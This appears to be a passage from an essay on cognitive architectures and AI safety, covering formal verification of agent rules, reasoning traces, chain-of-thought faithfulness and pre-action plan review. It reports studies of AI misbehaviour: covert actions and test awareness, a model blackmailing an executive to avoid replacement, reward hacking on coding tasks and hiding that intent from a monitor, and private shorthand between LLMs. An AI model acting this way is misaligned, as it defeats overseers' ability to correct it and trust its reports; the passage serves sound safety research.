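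Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model follows such an ordering. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert behaviour. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. *The Shadow Self* (2026) reports that LLMs can still behave in risky ways after extensive safety training, particularly under pressure. It lists deception, coercion and privacy violations among the risks.

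*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) argues that training on human approval mainly shapes a model's surface behaviour, and that adding intrinsic motives on top of that training could cause unforeseen conflicts between the two. It calls for machines that are kind for kindness's sake, a position close to Byrnes's. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that sufficiently advanced agents will treat human safety requirements as external constraints, leaving developers to rely on the threat of modification or termination.

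According to *Against Coercion*, control by threat works only if the AI values its own survival and its designers can keep a permanent advantage over it. A system with little interest in survival would be harder to threaten, but it would also have less reason to resist correction. Faithfully copying Clarion's physical drives would give a system an interest in survival. A complete set of human motives therefore looks more like a risk than a safety feature, although particular social motives may prove worth copying once researchers understand them.

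### What formal checks can prove

The case that readable rules would improve safety is stronger than the case for human-like motives, because a computer can check the rules exhaustively. A program called a model checker takes a description of a system's possible states and the steps between them, and explores every state the system could reach. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for ACT-R and Soar models.

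Their simplest example is an agent that may be hungry, thirsty or both, and that eats before it drinks. It has four states. If it is both hungry and thirsty, it eats, drinks and stops, and from the other three states it stops sooner. Checking these four states therefore proves that the agent always stops with both needs met. Trial runs can't give the same certainty about a larger system unless they cover every case.

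Ganeriwala and colleagues prepared models for such checks but did not run them. They translated three toy models by hand into the language of the model checker nuXmv and found the work tedious and error-prone. They also left out Soar's chunking and the randomness in ACT-R's memory retrieval. Earlier projects that they describe had gone further. Langenfeld and colleagues translated ACT-R models into a form that a computer could check for deadlocks and faulty rules, and a 2025 framework did something similar for the safety of Soar agents.

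Learning is an important omission, because a proof covers only the rules the agent has when the check runs. Soar writes a new rule after solving an impasse, and Clarion extracts rules from its successes, so new rules in either system could invalidate an earlier proof. An engineer could require the checker to approve every new rule before the agent uses it. This would suit small sets of rules with exact conditions, but Clarion's new top level also holds facts in ordinary sentences, which a model checker can't process without a translation.

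Using an LLM to interpret images creates a further gap. Suppose a household agent has the rule "never hand a knife to a child", and a model checker has proved that the program blocks the action whenever working memory contains the fact that the recipient is a child. If the LLM misidentifies a child in the camera image as a short adult, the rule does not apply and the agent can hand over the knife, even though the proof is still valid.

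Rules are also less binding when an LLM receives them as text. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of email in a simulated company. Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced this to 37%. Newer models may comply more often, but a program that blocked the email would not have depended on the model's compliance. Clarion can enforce its rules by using them to choose actions directly, but not by putting them into a prompt.

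The motives may be the least readable part of the 2025 design, because fine-tuned LLMs may activate the drives, set the goals and estimate the reward. The formula for drive strength is easy to inspect, but this advantage is lost if an LLM replaces it. A person could then see that the current goal is to fetch a knife, but not why the system chose that goal, because the reasons would be hidden in the network's weights.

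Records of what a system did are useful even without proofs. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, reviewed 36 architectures that store traces of their own processing. They give the example of a household robot that schedules the washing for a sunny day. If the forecast changes, the robot can use its trace to find the decisions that relied on the forecast and revise only those. A person could use the same trace to find out why the washing has not been done. Nolte and colleagues consider such records promising for explanation, but found no shared standards or benchmarks for judging them.

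### How far to trust what an LLM writes

A trace made of an LLM's sentences is useful only if the sentences reflect what produced the behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

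Written reasoning can still expose a great deal of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, often after writing openly that it would. A second LLM that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such thoughts, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning therefore have to be careful about rewarding reasoning that looks good.

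Clarion's division into parts makes a system easier to inspect if the parts are LLMs that communicate only in text. Within a single LLM, a later word depends on hidden internal states as well as on the words already written. But when one LLM passes another only the message "try the kitchen", a person who reads the message has seen everything that passed between them. The reader still can't see why the sender wrote it, and training the two together for results could turn their messages into a private shorthand, much as GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes on puzzle games. Any agent made of several LLMs that communicate only in text has the same advantage, whether or not its design is based on a psychological theory.

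In *Capabilities and Alignment of LLM Cognitive Architectures* (2023), Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in modelling the brain, argued that agents built around LLMs would be easier to align than agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Designers can state such an agent's goal in plain language instead of relying on a reward signal to produce it. The agent also plans in sentences, so a person or a separate copy of the LLM can review a plan before the agent carries it out.

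One reply is that the stated goal is only an instruction to a network that already has its own tendencies, as the blackmail experiment illustrates. Another is that the argument suits the agents of 2023 better than current ones, because developers now train LLMs heavily by reinforcement learning on results, which brings back some of the problem Herd hoped to avoid. A reviewer that is a copy of the planner may also share its blind spots. Herd himself later warned in *LLM AGI May Reason About Its Goals and Discover Misalignments by Default* (2025) that an agent that thinks hard enough about what it wants may conclude that its goals differ from the ones its designers wrote down.

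These replies weaken the claim that such agents are easy to align, but there is still a good case for reviewing an agent's plans before it acts. The review doesn't require drives or a two-level mind, so any harness could include it. Researchers could test it by mixing harmful plans, including some that the planner has disguised as harmless, with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful plans the reviewer catches.
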